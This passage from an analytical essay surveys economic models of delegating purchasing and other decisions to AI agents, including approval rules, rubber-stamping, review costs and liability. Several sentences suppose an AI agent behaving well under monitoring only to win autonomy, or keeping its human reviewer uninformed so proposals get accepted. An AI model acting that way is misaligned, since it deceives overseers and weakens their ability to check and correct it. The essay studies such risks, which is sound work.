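Fudenberg and Liang found that a principal deciding in which groups of cases to use the AI should rank the groups by how close their success rates are to 0.5, the rate at which she would be indifferent between treating everyone and treating no one. She should use the AI in the closest groups, up to a cutoff that depends on how much weight she gives the worst case.

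In their example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients aged 18–39, 7/10 of those aged 40–75 and 1/10 of those over 75. Under their formula, a principal should stop using the AI for a group once the weight reaches 1/(1 + 2d), where d is the distance between the group's success rate and 0.5. The threshold is 0.9 for the youngest group, 0.71 for the middle one and 0.56 for the oldest. A principal with a weight of 0.6 would use the AI for everyone except the over-75s.

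The oldest group is harder to protect because restricting the AI's inputs can't guarantee a success rate above the group's average. No matter how little the AI knows about patients over 75, nine in ten of those it treats may not benefit. In the youngest group, the principal can bring the guaranteed success rate close to 44%.

The indifference point is 0.5 only because a useless upgrade loses the firm as much as a good one gains. If a useless upgrade lost three times as much as a good one gained, the point would move to 0.75, and the order in which the firm should hand over its groups could change.

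This ranking is practical because a firm can estimate success rates from its own records. It also differs from the common advice to start with routine cases. If 95% of requests of a certain kind are worth granting, a cautious firm should approve them all automatically, without asking an AI to judge them. The firm gets more from the AI's judgement on requests that its staff find hard to decide.

### Any problem or a bounded class

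In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Daniel Herrmann, Benjamin Levinstein and their co-authors ask how aligned an agent must be before a principal should let it make every decision. Their principal is also unsure what the agent believes and wants, but she assigns probabilities to the possibilities and cares about the average result.

They begin with an agent that shares her values but not her beliefs. Kevin Dorst and colleagues had earlier proved that she will prefer the agent's choice in every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" it. Total trust means that, for any quantity, if she learns that the agent expects it to be at least a certain amount, she will then expect at least that amount too. For example, if she learns that the agent expects a service to save at least $5,000, she must also come to expect savings of at least $5,000.

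Herrmann and colleagues prove a second theorem, which covers agents with different values. A principal should be willing to hand over every decision to such an agent only if, once she had learned exactly what it believes and wants, it would share all her strict preferences between actions. The proof constructs a decision that exploits any disagreement. Suppose that in some circumstances a firm would want a monthly plan and the agent a three-year contract. Herrmann and colleagues then consider a choice between two actions that differ only in those circumstances. Whenever the choice matters, the agent chooses against the firm's preference, so the firm does better by keeping that decision.

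The proof works only if such a choice could come up. A principal who limits the agent to certain kinds of decision can rule it out, and may then delegate despite the disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain that costs $x if it stays dry and returns $(1 − x) if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%, but she thinks it is badly underconfident. She is sure it will rain if the agent's estimate is 60%, and sure it won't if the estimate is 40%.

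She should let the agent decide, whatever x is. If x is below 0.4, the agent always accepts the bet, as she would have. If x is above 0.6, the agent always refuses, and so would she. In between, the agent accepts only when it is going to rain, which is better than anything she could do alone. Yet the two still disagree. If x is 0.9 and the agent says 60%, it will refuse a bet that she would want to take after hearing this.

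The disagreement here is about beliefs, but the same can happen with disagreements about values, as with the biased agent that could choose only the free tier or the $10,000 plan. Herrmann and colleagues say that if the agent would get some permitted decisions wrong, the principal should compare average results over the problems likely to arise.

They also warn about what they call the agent's reach, meaning the options and problems available to it. A more capable agent will face different problems than the principal would have. Their examples include manipulation techniques that people lack and high-stakes automated negotiations that people would never enter.

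In one of their examples, two people have the same beliefs and values, but one can choose among three boxes with uncertain contents and the other among five. Both open a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. The first person makes an average of 0.67 per box and the second makes 1.90, only because the two extra boxes are good. Delegation could just as easily be a mistake if the boxes were worse, even if the principal would accept the agent's choices on any given problem.

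Limits can make a firm more willing to delegate by keeping the agent's decisions close to those on which the firm has already seen it perform. For example, a purchasing agent that negotiates with vendors may receive offers of multi-year contracts that no employee would have asked for. A rule allowing only monthly subscriptions prevents the agent from accepting them, though the firm also loses any unusually good multi-year deals.

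### A default plus a range of discretion

To compare average results, a principal has to know how often different circumstances arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this. In its example, a company is entering a new market, and a local manager sees the conditions there but tends to want a larger investment than headquarters does. Headquarters knows the size of this bias and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss.

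A fixed limit does not help such a principal. If the limit leaves the agent any useful choice, then in some circumstance the agent will get exactly what it wants and the principal will suffer the full bias. With actions from 0 to 1, she should delegate freely if the bias is at most 0.5 and otherwise choose 0.5 herself. The cap helped in the standard case because the principal knew that all needs were equally likely.

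The firm can do better than either free delegation or deciding alone by choosing the limits at random. Suppose the sign-in agent overspends by $5,000. Both options then have a worst-case loss of 0.25. The firm could instead buy a $2,500 plan with probability one third and otherwise let the agent choose any plan from $5,000 to $10,000. Mixing the two cuts the worst average loss to 0.188, because the small plan does badly when the firm needs a lot, while the agent's choice does badly when it needs little.

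The best rule, with a loss of 0.166, always offers a default plan of about $4,080. It never permits a plan between that and about $5,920, but it sometimes permits a range above this gap, with a random floor and ceiling. The gap keeps the agent from choosing a plan larger than the default when the firm needs nothing. The agent would then prefer a $5,000 plan, but no permitted plan above the gap is closer to $5,000 than the default is.

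For biases between 0.5 and 1, the principal would decide alone if she could set only fixed limits, so random limits create some delegation. He and colleagues also show that the same rule remains best if she knows only the bias's direction and its largest possible size.

Few firms would set spending limits at random. A payment system could easily do so, but an agent could defeat the rule by resubmitting a request until it drew a generous limit. The default and the gap are more familiar than random limits. He and colleagues compare them to a company where a manager can keep investment at its routine level or clear a hurdle to get access to a much larger budget.

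### What the models leave out

All of these principals set their limits once, whereas a real firm can watch the agent and change them. Fudenberg and Liang note that delegating early would show whether the AI is aligned, but at the risk of early harm. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses between deciding herself and delegating, using a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. The principal generally settled on the better option, as long as results didn't vary too much from one decision to the next. Herrmann and colleagues caution that this approach is less suitable when a single mistake could be very harmful.

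Monitoring also gives the agent a reason to behave differently. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models a relationship in which today's monitoring affects tomorrow's permissions, so the prospect of more autonomy can encourage good behaviour now. A misaligned agent that cares about the future might behave well for the same reason, and a clean record under tight limits would then be weak evidence of how it would act under loose ones.

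In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI either fully shares the principal's aims or fully opposes them, and in the worst case the data are also as unhelpful as possible. Most flawed software is somewhere in between. An agent that merely favours the quickest vendor would do less damage than that worst case, so the principal in their model may refuse an AI that would have served her well.

The models also assume that the limits hold. Fudenberg and Liang let the principal pick her bounds and leave open how to derive them from real data. An AI that was never given the list of projects the firm is about to cancel might still work it out from calendars and staffing records. If it could identify useless requests with certainty, the quota of 25 would have a worst case of −0.25 instead of −0.15. At a weight of 0.6, the arrangement would then be worth −0.05, and the firm would have done better to refuse.

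## The case that human approval leaves the agent in effective control

A firm that doesn't trust an AI agent to act within fixed limits can require a person to approve everything the agent proposes. That person has the final say, but her actual control depends on how much she learns about each proposal before accepting it. Aghion and Tirole modelled how much a boss in this position chooses to learn and how her checking affects her subordinate's own research.

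### Who learns what

In the model, the principal and the agent can carry out at most one of at least three projects, which all look the same at first. Doing nothing has a payoff of zero. For each side, at least one project is so bad that an uninformed party would rather do nothing than pick at random.

The principal's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite project gives the agent a private benefit b, which for an employee might be an easier workload or better career prospects. The principal earns αB on average from the agent's favourite, where α is congruence, and the agent gets βb on average from the principal's favourite. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1.

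The principal and the agent can each try to learn what the projects pay. The principal succeeds with probability E, at cost g_P(E), and the agent succeeds with probability e, at cost g_A(e). Each cost rises increasingly steeply with the probability of success. Whoever fails learns nothing.

Suppose the principal keeps formal authority, so the agent can only make proposals. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she accepts. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The average payoffs are:

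- for the principal, EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- for the agent, Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The uninformed principal accepts the proposal, even though she knows the agent has picked its favourite project, because it is worth αB to her on average. Refusing is worth nothing, and picking another project blindly would probably lose money.

Both sides put in effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them, which gives two conditions:

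- for the principal, (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)
- for the agent, (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The left side of the first condition is the principal's gain from being informed. She gets B instead of the αeB she can expect from relying on the agent, so she checks less when the agent is well informed or its preferences are close to hers. In the second condition, the agent benefits from its own research only when the principal is uninformed, so it does less research when she checks more.

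### The cost of interfering

To see how much this loss of initiative can matter, suppose B and b are both 1, α and β are both 0.8, the principal's cost is E² and the agent's cost is e²/2. If the principal keeps formal authority, she becomes informed with probability 1/6 and the agent with probability 5/6, and her payoff is about 0.69. If she irrevocably gives the decision to the agent, the agent does enough research to be certain of the answer and she stops checking. Her payoff rises to 0.80, although she no longer controls the decision.

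A principal who wants to keep formal authority could promise not to interfere, but she would be tempted to look at the proposals anyway. The promise becomes believable if she is too busy to check them. If her cost of checking doubles in this example, E falls to 1/16, the agent's effort rises to 15/16 and her payoff rises to 0.76. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should always take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they show more initiative when she has less time for each.

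### An agent that is always informed

An AI purchasing agent will usually compare vendors as thoroughly whether or not the firm tends to overrule it. Setting e = 1 is the simplest way to represent this. Initiative would matter again if a human employee's effort also affected the decision, as it does in the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by Athey, Bryan and Gans.

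Let the stake B be 1 and the cost of review be kE²/2, where a higher k means proposals are harder to check. The principal's payoff is then E + (1 − E)α − kE²/2, which she maximizes by choosing effort E = (1 − α)/k, capped at 1.

Suppose the best sign-in service is worth $10,000 to the firm, the agent's choices are worth $9,000 on average, and k is 1. The manager who approves purchases should put in just enough effort to be informed 10% of the time, which leaves the agent to decide the other 90%. Her effort costs $50 per purchase and improves the result by $100 on average, so keeping formal authority is worth only $50, or 0.5% of the $10,000 at stake.

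She also overrules the agent less often than she is informed, because she and the agent often agree. If the agent's favourite is either exactly what she wants or worth nothing to her, α is the probability that they agree, and she rejects one proposal in 100.

| Congruence α | Review cost k | Reviewer is informed | Agent decides | Reviewer overrules | Value of keeping formal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
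| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 80% | 4% | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% | 0.00005 |

Doubling the cost of review halves E, and so does halving the gap between α and 1. Better agents therefore get less scrutiny.

With e fixed at 1, the principal cannot lose the agent's initiative, so giving up formal authority never benefits her. Being busy no longer helps her either, since a higher k only lowers her payoff. Under this model, firms have a reason to keep approval rules for AI agents even when the approvals change very little. A cost the model leaves out, such as the delay while a project waits for a signature, could easily exceed $50.

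The result also depends on the stake. If a $100,000 contract with the same congruence took no more work to check than a $10,000 one, the manager would check it fully. Rubber-stamping is most likely for purchases that are small compared with the work of reviewing them. An agent that is sometimes uninformed also gets more scrutiny. If e were fixed at 0.8 in the main example, E would be 28%.

In many firms the reviewer is an employee, not the principal, and doesn't bear the losses from errors she misses. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become more costly as the system becomes more reliable. Cachon explains in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that workers put in less effort because they expect careful review to find nothing. Suppose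 a check takes effort that an employee values at $20, and the firm can reward her only for errors she catches. If one proposal in ten contains an error, the firm must pay her $200 per catch to make checking worth her effort. If only one in 100 does, it must pay $2,000, and the checks are worth paying for only if an average error costs the firm more than $2,000.

It may also be unclear who gains the control that the reviewer loses. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it presents them, even if managers still sign off. But the company that trained the model shaped those choices, and its customers can't undo the training. Park compared an open model before and after it was trained in its developer's values, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation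 when circumstances called for it. A manager who approves such a system's proposals without scrutiny is partly deferring to the company that trained it.

An approval rule can give the agent a reason to keep the reviewer uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate volunteers information that makes the boss's checking easier only if the chance that the boss's preferred option also suits the subordinate (β) is greater than the chance that the subordinate knows which option it prefers (e). A subordinate that always knows what it prefers (e = 1) never volunteers such information, because an informed boss can only take decisions away from it. An AI agent may have no private benefit to protect, but one trained to get its proposals accepted could behave similarly.

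### Overload and urgency

One manager may have to approve proposals from many agents. If the cost of review depends on her total effort, her best effort per proposal with m agents is (1 − α)/(km). With ten agents in the main example, she puts in the same total effort as with one and is informed about only 1% of purchases. Her right to overrule is worth $50 across all ten purchases, the same amount it was worth for a single purchase with one agent.

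Long tasks also make human approval a weaker check on the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences, and recommends choosing when to require a human decision based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that a reviewer would otherwise have to follow, among other things, the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool use and exchanges with other software. After many requests, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as "approval fatigue".

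People can leave decisions to a machine through inattention, even without a conflict of interest. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the impact of artificial Intelligence*, distinguish prediction, which machines can supply cheaply, from judgement, which is working out what the possible outcomes are worth. They show that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. For example, a manager with time to think about only ten of 100 purchases might leave the other 90 to a machine. Her judgement could improve those decisions, but she has better uses for her attention.

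Urgency shifts real authority to the agent because checking takes time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a project earns money only until a fixed date, and the principal has to decide how long to investigate before accepting the agent's proposal. Each extra day of waiting costs her a day's income from the agent's choice. She gains from that day only if she learns which project she prefers, and her gain is the difference in income between that project and the agent's over the time left.

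Suppose each day of checking gives her a one-in-five chance of finding the answer. If α is 0.9 and she ignores interest, she should immediately approve anything the firm will use for less than about 45 days. She would approve a one-month subscription without checking, but might look into one that lasts a year. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose proposal the boss wouldn't like may gain by submitting it late, and that a suspicious boss should examine late proposals more closely.

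After-the-fact review removes the time pressure, but the agent keeps some real authority because overruling it costs money. If cancelling a subscription costs $500, a manager who knows of a better service will still keep the agent's choice when the better one would gain the firm less than that.

### How a limit can produce rubber-stamping

In the basic model, the agent's favourite project never loses the principal money. A footnote covers the case in which one of the projects the agent might propose would lose her money. An uninformed principal will then accept a proposal only if the agent gives her verifiable evidence that it isn't the harmful one.

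Suppose 95 out of every 100 purchases an AI agent proposes would earn the firm $1,000 each. The other five would lose it $30,000 each, because the contracts renew automatically for three years. The firm would lose an average of $550 per proposal if the manager approved them all without investigating, so she refuses any she hasn't investigated. If the firm bans contracts with automatic renewal and the ban stops all five bad purchases, approving the rest without investigating gains the firm an average of $950 for each of the original 100 proposals. The manager may still have to sign off on each purchase, but she has no reason to read any of them.

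Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, but they note that a principal might raise it by enforcing rules that restrict what subordinates can do. In the version with an AI agent, a rule that raises congruence (α) from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the reviewer's effort. Limits on the agent therefore substitute for review, and a firm that adds a spending cap to an approval rule should expect people to check less.

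A limit that only partly works can have a worse effect. Suppose the manager can spend $5,000 × E² to learn, with probability E, whether a proposal is harmful. The table compares no ban, a ban that catches two of the five harmful purchases, and a ban that catches all five.

| Rule, per 100 proposals | Chance that the manager investigates successfully | Useful purchases approved | Harmful purchases approved | Firm's net gain |
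|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 9.5% | 9 | 0 | $4,500 |
| Approval and a ban that catches two harmful purchases | 9.2% | 95 | 2.7 | $9,100 |
| Approval and a ban that catches all five | 0% | 95 | 0 | $95,000 |

Blind approval becomes worthwhile once fewer than one in 31 of the proposals that reach the manager is harmful. The partial ban lowers the harmful share to just below this level, so she accepts whatever she hasn't managed to investigate, and harmful purchases rise from none to almost three. The firm still gains slightly on average because 86 more useful purchases go ahead.

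In all three rows a person approves every purchase, so the agent formally has no discretion. Yet either ban greatly increases the number of purchases the agent effectively decides.

The firm could also make approval more useful by having the manager refuse to sign until the agent shows her the renewal clause, which she can read in a minute without knowing anything about sign-in services. Aghion and Tirole similarly recommend that the principal rule out projects that everyone can recognise as harmful in advance, and keep a veto for those whose harm becomes clear only later.

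### Delegation under another name

When α is 0.9 and k is 1, checking a purchase thoroughly would cost $5,000 and improve the result by only $1,000, so the manager is right not to do it. The firm would lose just $50 per purchase if it dropped the approval rule, which means that even with the rule, it is effectively delegating the decision to the agent.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss in a firm can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. Subordinates can decide only through informal understandings that both sides find worth keeping. A firm has the same kind of power over an AI agent. With human staff, a boss may let a decision stand to encourage initiative, even when she knows a better one. She has no such reason with an AI agent that is always informed. She usually leaves its decisions alone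 only because checking or reversing them is expensive.

Leaving most actions unchecked can also be the cheapest policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simple model of a firm that pays for each review and suffers some expected harm from each unreviewed action. The harm per action grows as the unreviewed share rises, because errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. If even the first unreviewed action would do more harm than a review costs, the firm should review everything. In an example where the first unreviewed action does a third as much harm as a review costs, the firm should review about a fifth of actions. The example is only illustrative, but a firm that openly reviews a fifth of purchases may well get more careful reviews than one that asks for a signature on every purchase.

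Some users already ration their attention in this way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who reported checking less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the system had done well before. Some delegated deliberately, choosing to leave low-priority work unchecked. Others lost control without noticing and realised only afterwards that they had stopped evaluating the system's work, in one case after it cited an article that didn't exist. A follow-up experiment also suggests this danger, as its 36 participants often missed hidden defects while feeling confident.

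Firms may keep approvals that add little partly because people like being in charge. In an experiment, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, found that people often kept authority when they would have earned more by delegating it. Nominal approval lets a manager remain the official decision-maker while the agent makes the decisions.

### When rubber-stamping does harm

Rubber-stamping is efficient in the model only because the principal bears all the losses. Suppose that each bad purchase in the earlier example still causes $30,000 in damage, but half of it falls on the firm's customers, perhaps through a leak of their data. The firm now expects to gain $200 from approving a proposal blindly, so it will do so without a ban, although the expected total for the firm and its customers is still a loss of $550.

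Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Firms therefore have a growing incentive to use agents whose work is unchecked and leave others to bear part of the risk. Checking one AI system with another may create false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for the resulting losses, which would restore the condition under which rubber-stamping is efficient.

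Customers and regulators may also rely on the signature, since they will probably assume that a person who approves every action understands what she is approving. Green (2022) argues that human oversight policies for government algorithms give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. The reviewer can end up with the blame instead. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warned that the reviewer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that the reviewer couldn't realistically have prevented.

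Legal liability can depend on who really decides. Aghion and Tirole noted growing support among legal specialists for holding directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities, since they then have more real control. On that reasoning, a manager who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day should bear less responsibility than one who approves three. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision but never exercises judgement isn't an overseer. Someone who monitors the system and can step in when necessary may provide better oversight without approving anything.

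Rubber-stamping can also make future reviews harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the critical thinking and knowledge that people need to supervise them. In the model, k rises over time, so the reviewer checks less and gets even less practice. A manager who ignores this effect could make the right choice about every purchase and still lose the ability to judge an important one.

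Improving the agent may speed up this decline. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a firm whose staff keep their skills by handling the cases that the AI gets wrong. A more reliable AI leaves fewer such cases, so the firm must reserve a larger share of work for staff to do themselves. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI to stay able to read them unaided. The share would be lower if checking correct results also built skill, but it would still rise with reliability unless checking built as much skill as diagnosing a failure. Few firms would accept such a high share for routine software purchases, where losing the skill might not matter much.

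Firms may struggle to tell from approval records how closely a manager is checking an agent's work. A manager who rejects one proposal in 100 may be checking every proposal from an agent that is right 99% of the time, or only one in 50 from an agent that is wrong half the time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening actual control. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation to make an independent judgement.

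## The case that oversight rules hold delegation back

An approval rule takes little time to follow if the approver barely looks at the proposal, but if the firm requires a careful review, the review may take as much time as the agent saves.

### When review takes too long

Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand. An AI agent can do it almost instantly, but the employee then spends 20 minutes reviewing the result, and 30% of results are so poor that she has to redo the task by hand. Delegating takes her 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes on average, which saves 22 minutes. If a new rule makes every review take 45 minutes, delegating takes an average of 63 minutes and she will do the task herself.

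She delegates every task if the review takes less than 42 minutes, and none if it takes longer. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) found similar jumps in a more general model where workers also choose how hard to check. A firm could lengthen its reviews several times with no visible effect, then lose a whole class of delegated tasks after one more small increase.

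If only one task in five needs the long review, the average review takes 25 minutes and a delegated task takes 43, so delegating is worthwhile again. This works if the firm picks the tasks at random after the agent has finished. If the employee knows in advance which tasks need the long review, she will do those by hand and delegate only the rest.

OpenAI researchers applied the same arithmetic to measured times in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. If they redid the task whenever the model's version wasn't better than a human expert's, they would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed with GPT-4o and 1.12 times with GPT-5. By that formula, a rule adding 45 minutes to each review would have wiped out GPT-5's advantage.

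Today's models fail less often, so review takes up a larger share of the time experts still spend. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even a model that never failed could make the experts in this workflow only about 3.6 times faster. If a rule doubled the review time, that limit would fall to 1.8.

Longer reviews do catch more errors. In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking reduces the chance of missing an error by the same proportion. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, and that a missed error takes ten hours to deal with later. In the 60-minute example, about 0.5% of results still contain an error after a 20-minute review, and almost none do after a 45-minute review. The extra 25 minutes of review save only about three minutes of later work per task. A 45-minute review would be the right length only if a missed error took about 2,250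 hours to deal with. If errors were harder to find, taking 15 minutes on average, the best review would last about 36 minutes.

An agent that improves enough should need no review. With the five-minute figure, review stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.9% of results contain an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the firm would have to review about 320 results and find no errors. A firm that does a type of task only a few times a month may keep reviewing results long after it could have stopped.

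Using another AI system as the reviewer reduces demands on staff but can still be wasteful. In an experiment by Lijo, one model checked every line of 20 financial briefs drafted by another and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the checking model write the briefs itself.

People sometimes save time with AI only because they miss its errors. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions, and by that standard the AI was wrong in 63% of cases. The clinician worked about a third faster with the AI but, according to the model, caught only 9% of its errors. If the clinician had caught and redone every wrong case without spending more time checking, using the AI would have taken 25% longer than working alone.

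### Keeping people in charge so that they make an effort

A firm may also leave a decision to an employee because she would stop working on it if an AI system decided. Athey and colleagues study this in a version of Aghion and Tirole's model, with the firm as principal and the employee as agent. The payoffs B, αB, b and βb are as before. The employee learns them with probability e, at a cost to her of g(e), while the AI learns which project is best for the firm with probability E, at no cost.

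If the employee has authority, she picks her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. The average payoffs are:

- for the firm, eαB + (1 − e)EB
- for the employee, eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has authority, it picks the firm's favourite when it is informed, and otherwise the firm accepts the employee's proposal. The payoffs become:

- for the firm, EB + (1 − E)eαB
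- for the employee, Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The employee's best effort satisfies (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) when she has authority and (1 − E)b = g′(e) when the AI does. If β is below 1, she works harder when she has authority, because her research can then get her the project she prefers even when the AI is informed.

If e_H and e_A are the two effort levels, subtracting one of the firm's payoffs from the other shows that AI authority is better for the firm when (1 − E)αe_A is greater than (α − E)e_H. Each side is the value that the employee's research adds to what the AI would achieve alone. If E is at least α, the AI should always decide.

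The working paper also gives a closed-form condition for one family of cost functions, but the ratio of the two effort levels in it appears to be inverted. As printed, the condition would favour the AI even in cases where the payoffs clearly favour the employee.

One such case has B = b = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and an effort cost of e^1.5/1.5. The marginal cost of effort is then √e, so effort under each form of authority equals the square of the left side of the corresponding condition. If the AI's reliability is 0.3, the employee's effort is 0.85² = 0.72 when she decides and 0.7² = 0.49 when the AI decides. The firm gets 0.73 under human authority and 0.61 under AI authority.

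| AI reliability E | Effort if the employee decides | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the employee decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.822 | 0.756 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.734 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.613 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.785 | 0.724 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
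| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.936 | 0.950 |

The AI should take over only when its reliability reaches almost 0.9. Below that level, the firm would do better without AI, because the AI's contribution doesn't make up for the employee's reduced effort. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may deliberately choose a less reliable AI than it could have. It may even prefer one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, since she will then do more research to avoid them.

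The preference for a weaker AI depends on how hard the employee would work alone. In this example she would be certain to find the answer without help. If b were 0.7 instead of 1, she would succeed only 49% of the time, and any improvement in the AI would benefit the firm as long as she still made the decision. The point at which the AI should take over would stay the same.

This argument supports leaving the task with a person who investigates it independently, but it gives little support to a rule under which she only reads the agent's proposal. It also applies better to decisions where the employee can learn things the AI can't, such as hiring, where a manager meets the applicants, than to routine software purchases. Even for decisions like hiring, a firm that could reward the employee's effort directly would have less reason to withhold authority from the AI.

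### Delay

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can be a significant burden and undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. Part of that burden is waiting for a review, which can take far longer than the review itself.

Suppose agents send a reviewer three requests an hour at random times, and each takes an average of 15 minutes to review. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and widely varying review times, an agent waits an average of one hour for an answer. If a rule adds three minutes to each review, the reviewer can still keep up, but the average wait rises to three hours. An agent that needs four approvals in a row would then wait 12 hours on average instead of four.

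A second reviewer would remove most of this delay, but the firm would have to pay another salary. The delay is a reason to prefer an employee over the agent only if the employee could do the same task without waiting for the same signature. A three-hour wait may also not matter for work that nobody needs before the next morning.

### Personal liability

Approvers can also be reluctant to delegate because they risk blame for an agent's mistakes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that medical AI tools that rely on a person may be more likely to expose hospitals and practitioners to liability, because an error may be connected to how the person used the tool. Dai and Singh (2021) model a physician's decision to use AI as a response to incentives and policy, so an accurate tool may still go unused.

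In the 60-minute example, suppose that 1% of the results the employee approves still contain an error, compared with 0.5% of the tasks she does by hand, and that each error costs her the equivalent of $3,000 in lost bonus and reputation. Approving the agent's work costs her an average of $15 more per task than doing it herself. The firm gains 22 minutes of her time, worth $22 at $60 an hour, so delegation is still worthwhile overall. But if the firm fills those minutes with other work, she gets none of the benefit and has a good reason to do the task herself.

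Moving liability away from the user can reduce adoption. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who can ask an AI system whether to take a risky course of action, and can then make the effort to check whether its answer is sound. If the expert is liable for harm to clients, she has the right incentives to check and to choose between the options. If the developer is liable, she can use the AI partly to shift the blame. But in some cases she uses it less, because she knows she won't bother to check its answers and a bad outcome would still damage her reputation.

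The expert in De Chiara and colleagues' paper receives the benefits of the risky action as well as the blame. Liability is more likely to discourage delegation when the approver takes the blame for an action that benefits someone else. A developer can also take on part of the risk. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generates, and De Chiara and colleagues expect this promise to encourage adoption.

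### Work moved to unapproved tools

The 45-minute review leads the employee to do the task herself only if she follows the rule. She could instead use an AI tool that the firm hasn't approved and spend five minutes skimming the result. If she notices a third of the bad results and redoes them, the task takes her 11 minutes on average, and 20% of her finished work is wrong.

The firm's records would show that she did the task by hand, even though the AI system did it with less oversight than before the rule. Lijo compares such arrangements by the cost of an error at which they break even. Compared with the original 20-minute review, the unapproved tool saves 27 minutes per task but lets through 20 extra errors per 100 tasks. The firm is therefore worse off if correcting an error takes more than 135 minutes.

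Huang and colleagues show that a shortage of time can have a similar effect even when the firm permits AI use. Some workers would rather do the task by hand but don't have time, and they are too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. They hand the whole task to the AI and check nothing. A firm that adds a long review to a worker's job without reducing her other work may therefore increase unsupervised delegation.

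### When a better-informed boss motivates staff

In Athey and colleagues' model, a better-informed AI makes the employee's own research less useful to her. The opposite can happen if the boss checks the employee's ideas instead of looking for alternatives. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) models an employee who works to produce an idea and a boss who then investigates what it is worth to each of them. If the boss learns nothing, she approves the idea.

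Suppose that six in ten of an employee's ideas would help both him and his boss, three would hurt both, and one would help him but hurt her. Each of them gains or loses 1 from an idea that goes ahead. If the boss approves everything, the employee gains an average of 0.4 per idea. If she investigates fully and rejects the ideas that would hurt her, he gains 0.6. He loses one idea that would have helped him but avoids three that would have hurt him, so he has more reason to produce ideas.

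If instead only one idea in ten hurts both and three help only the employee, he gets 0.8 when she approves everything and still 0.6 when she investigates, so her checking now discourages him. In Orzach and Quist's general condition, a better-informed boss motivates the employee if the ideas she would reject are, taken together, bad for him too.

The main example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. Designers found his interventions motivating because he noticed flaws they had missed and cared about good design as much as they did. If he had rejected good designs to cut costs, the same attention would have discouraged them.

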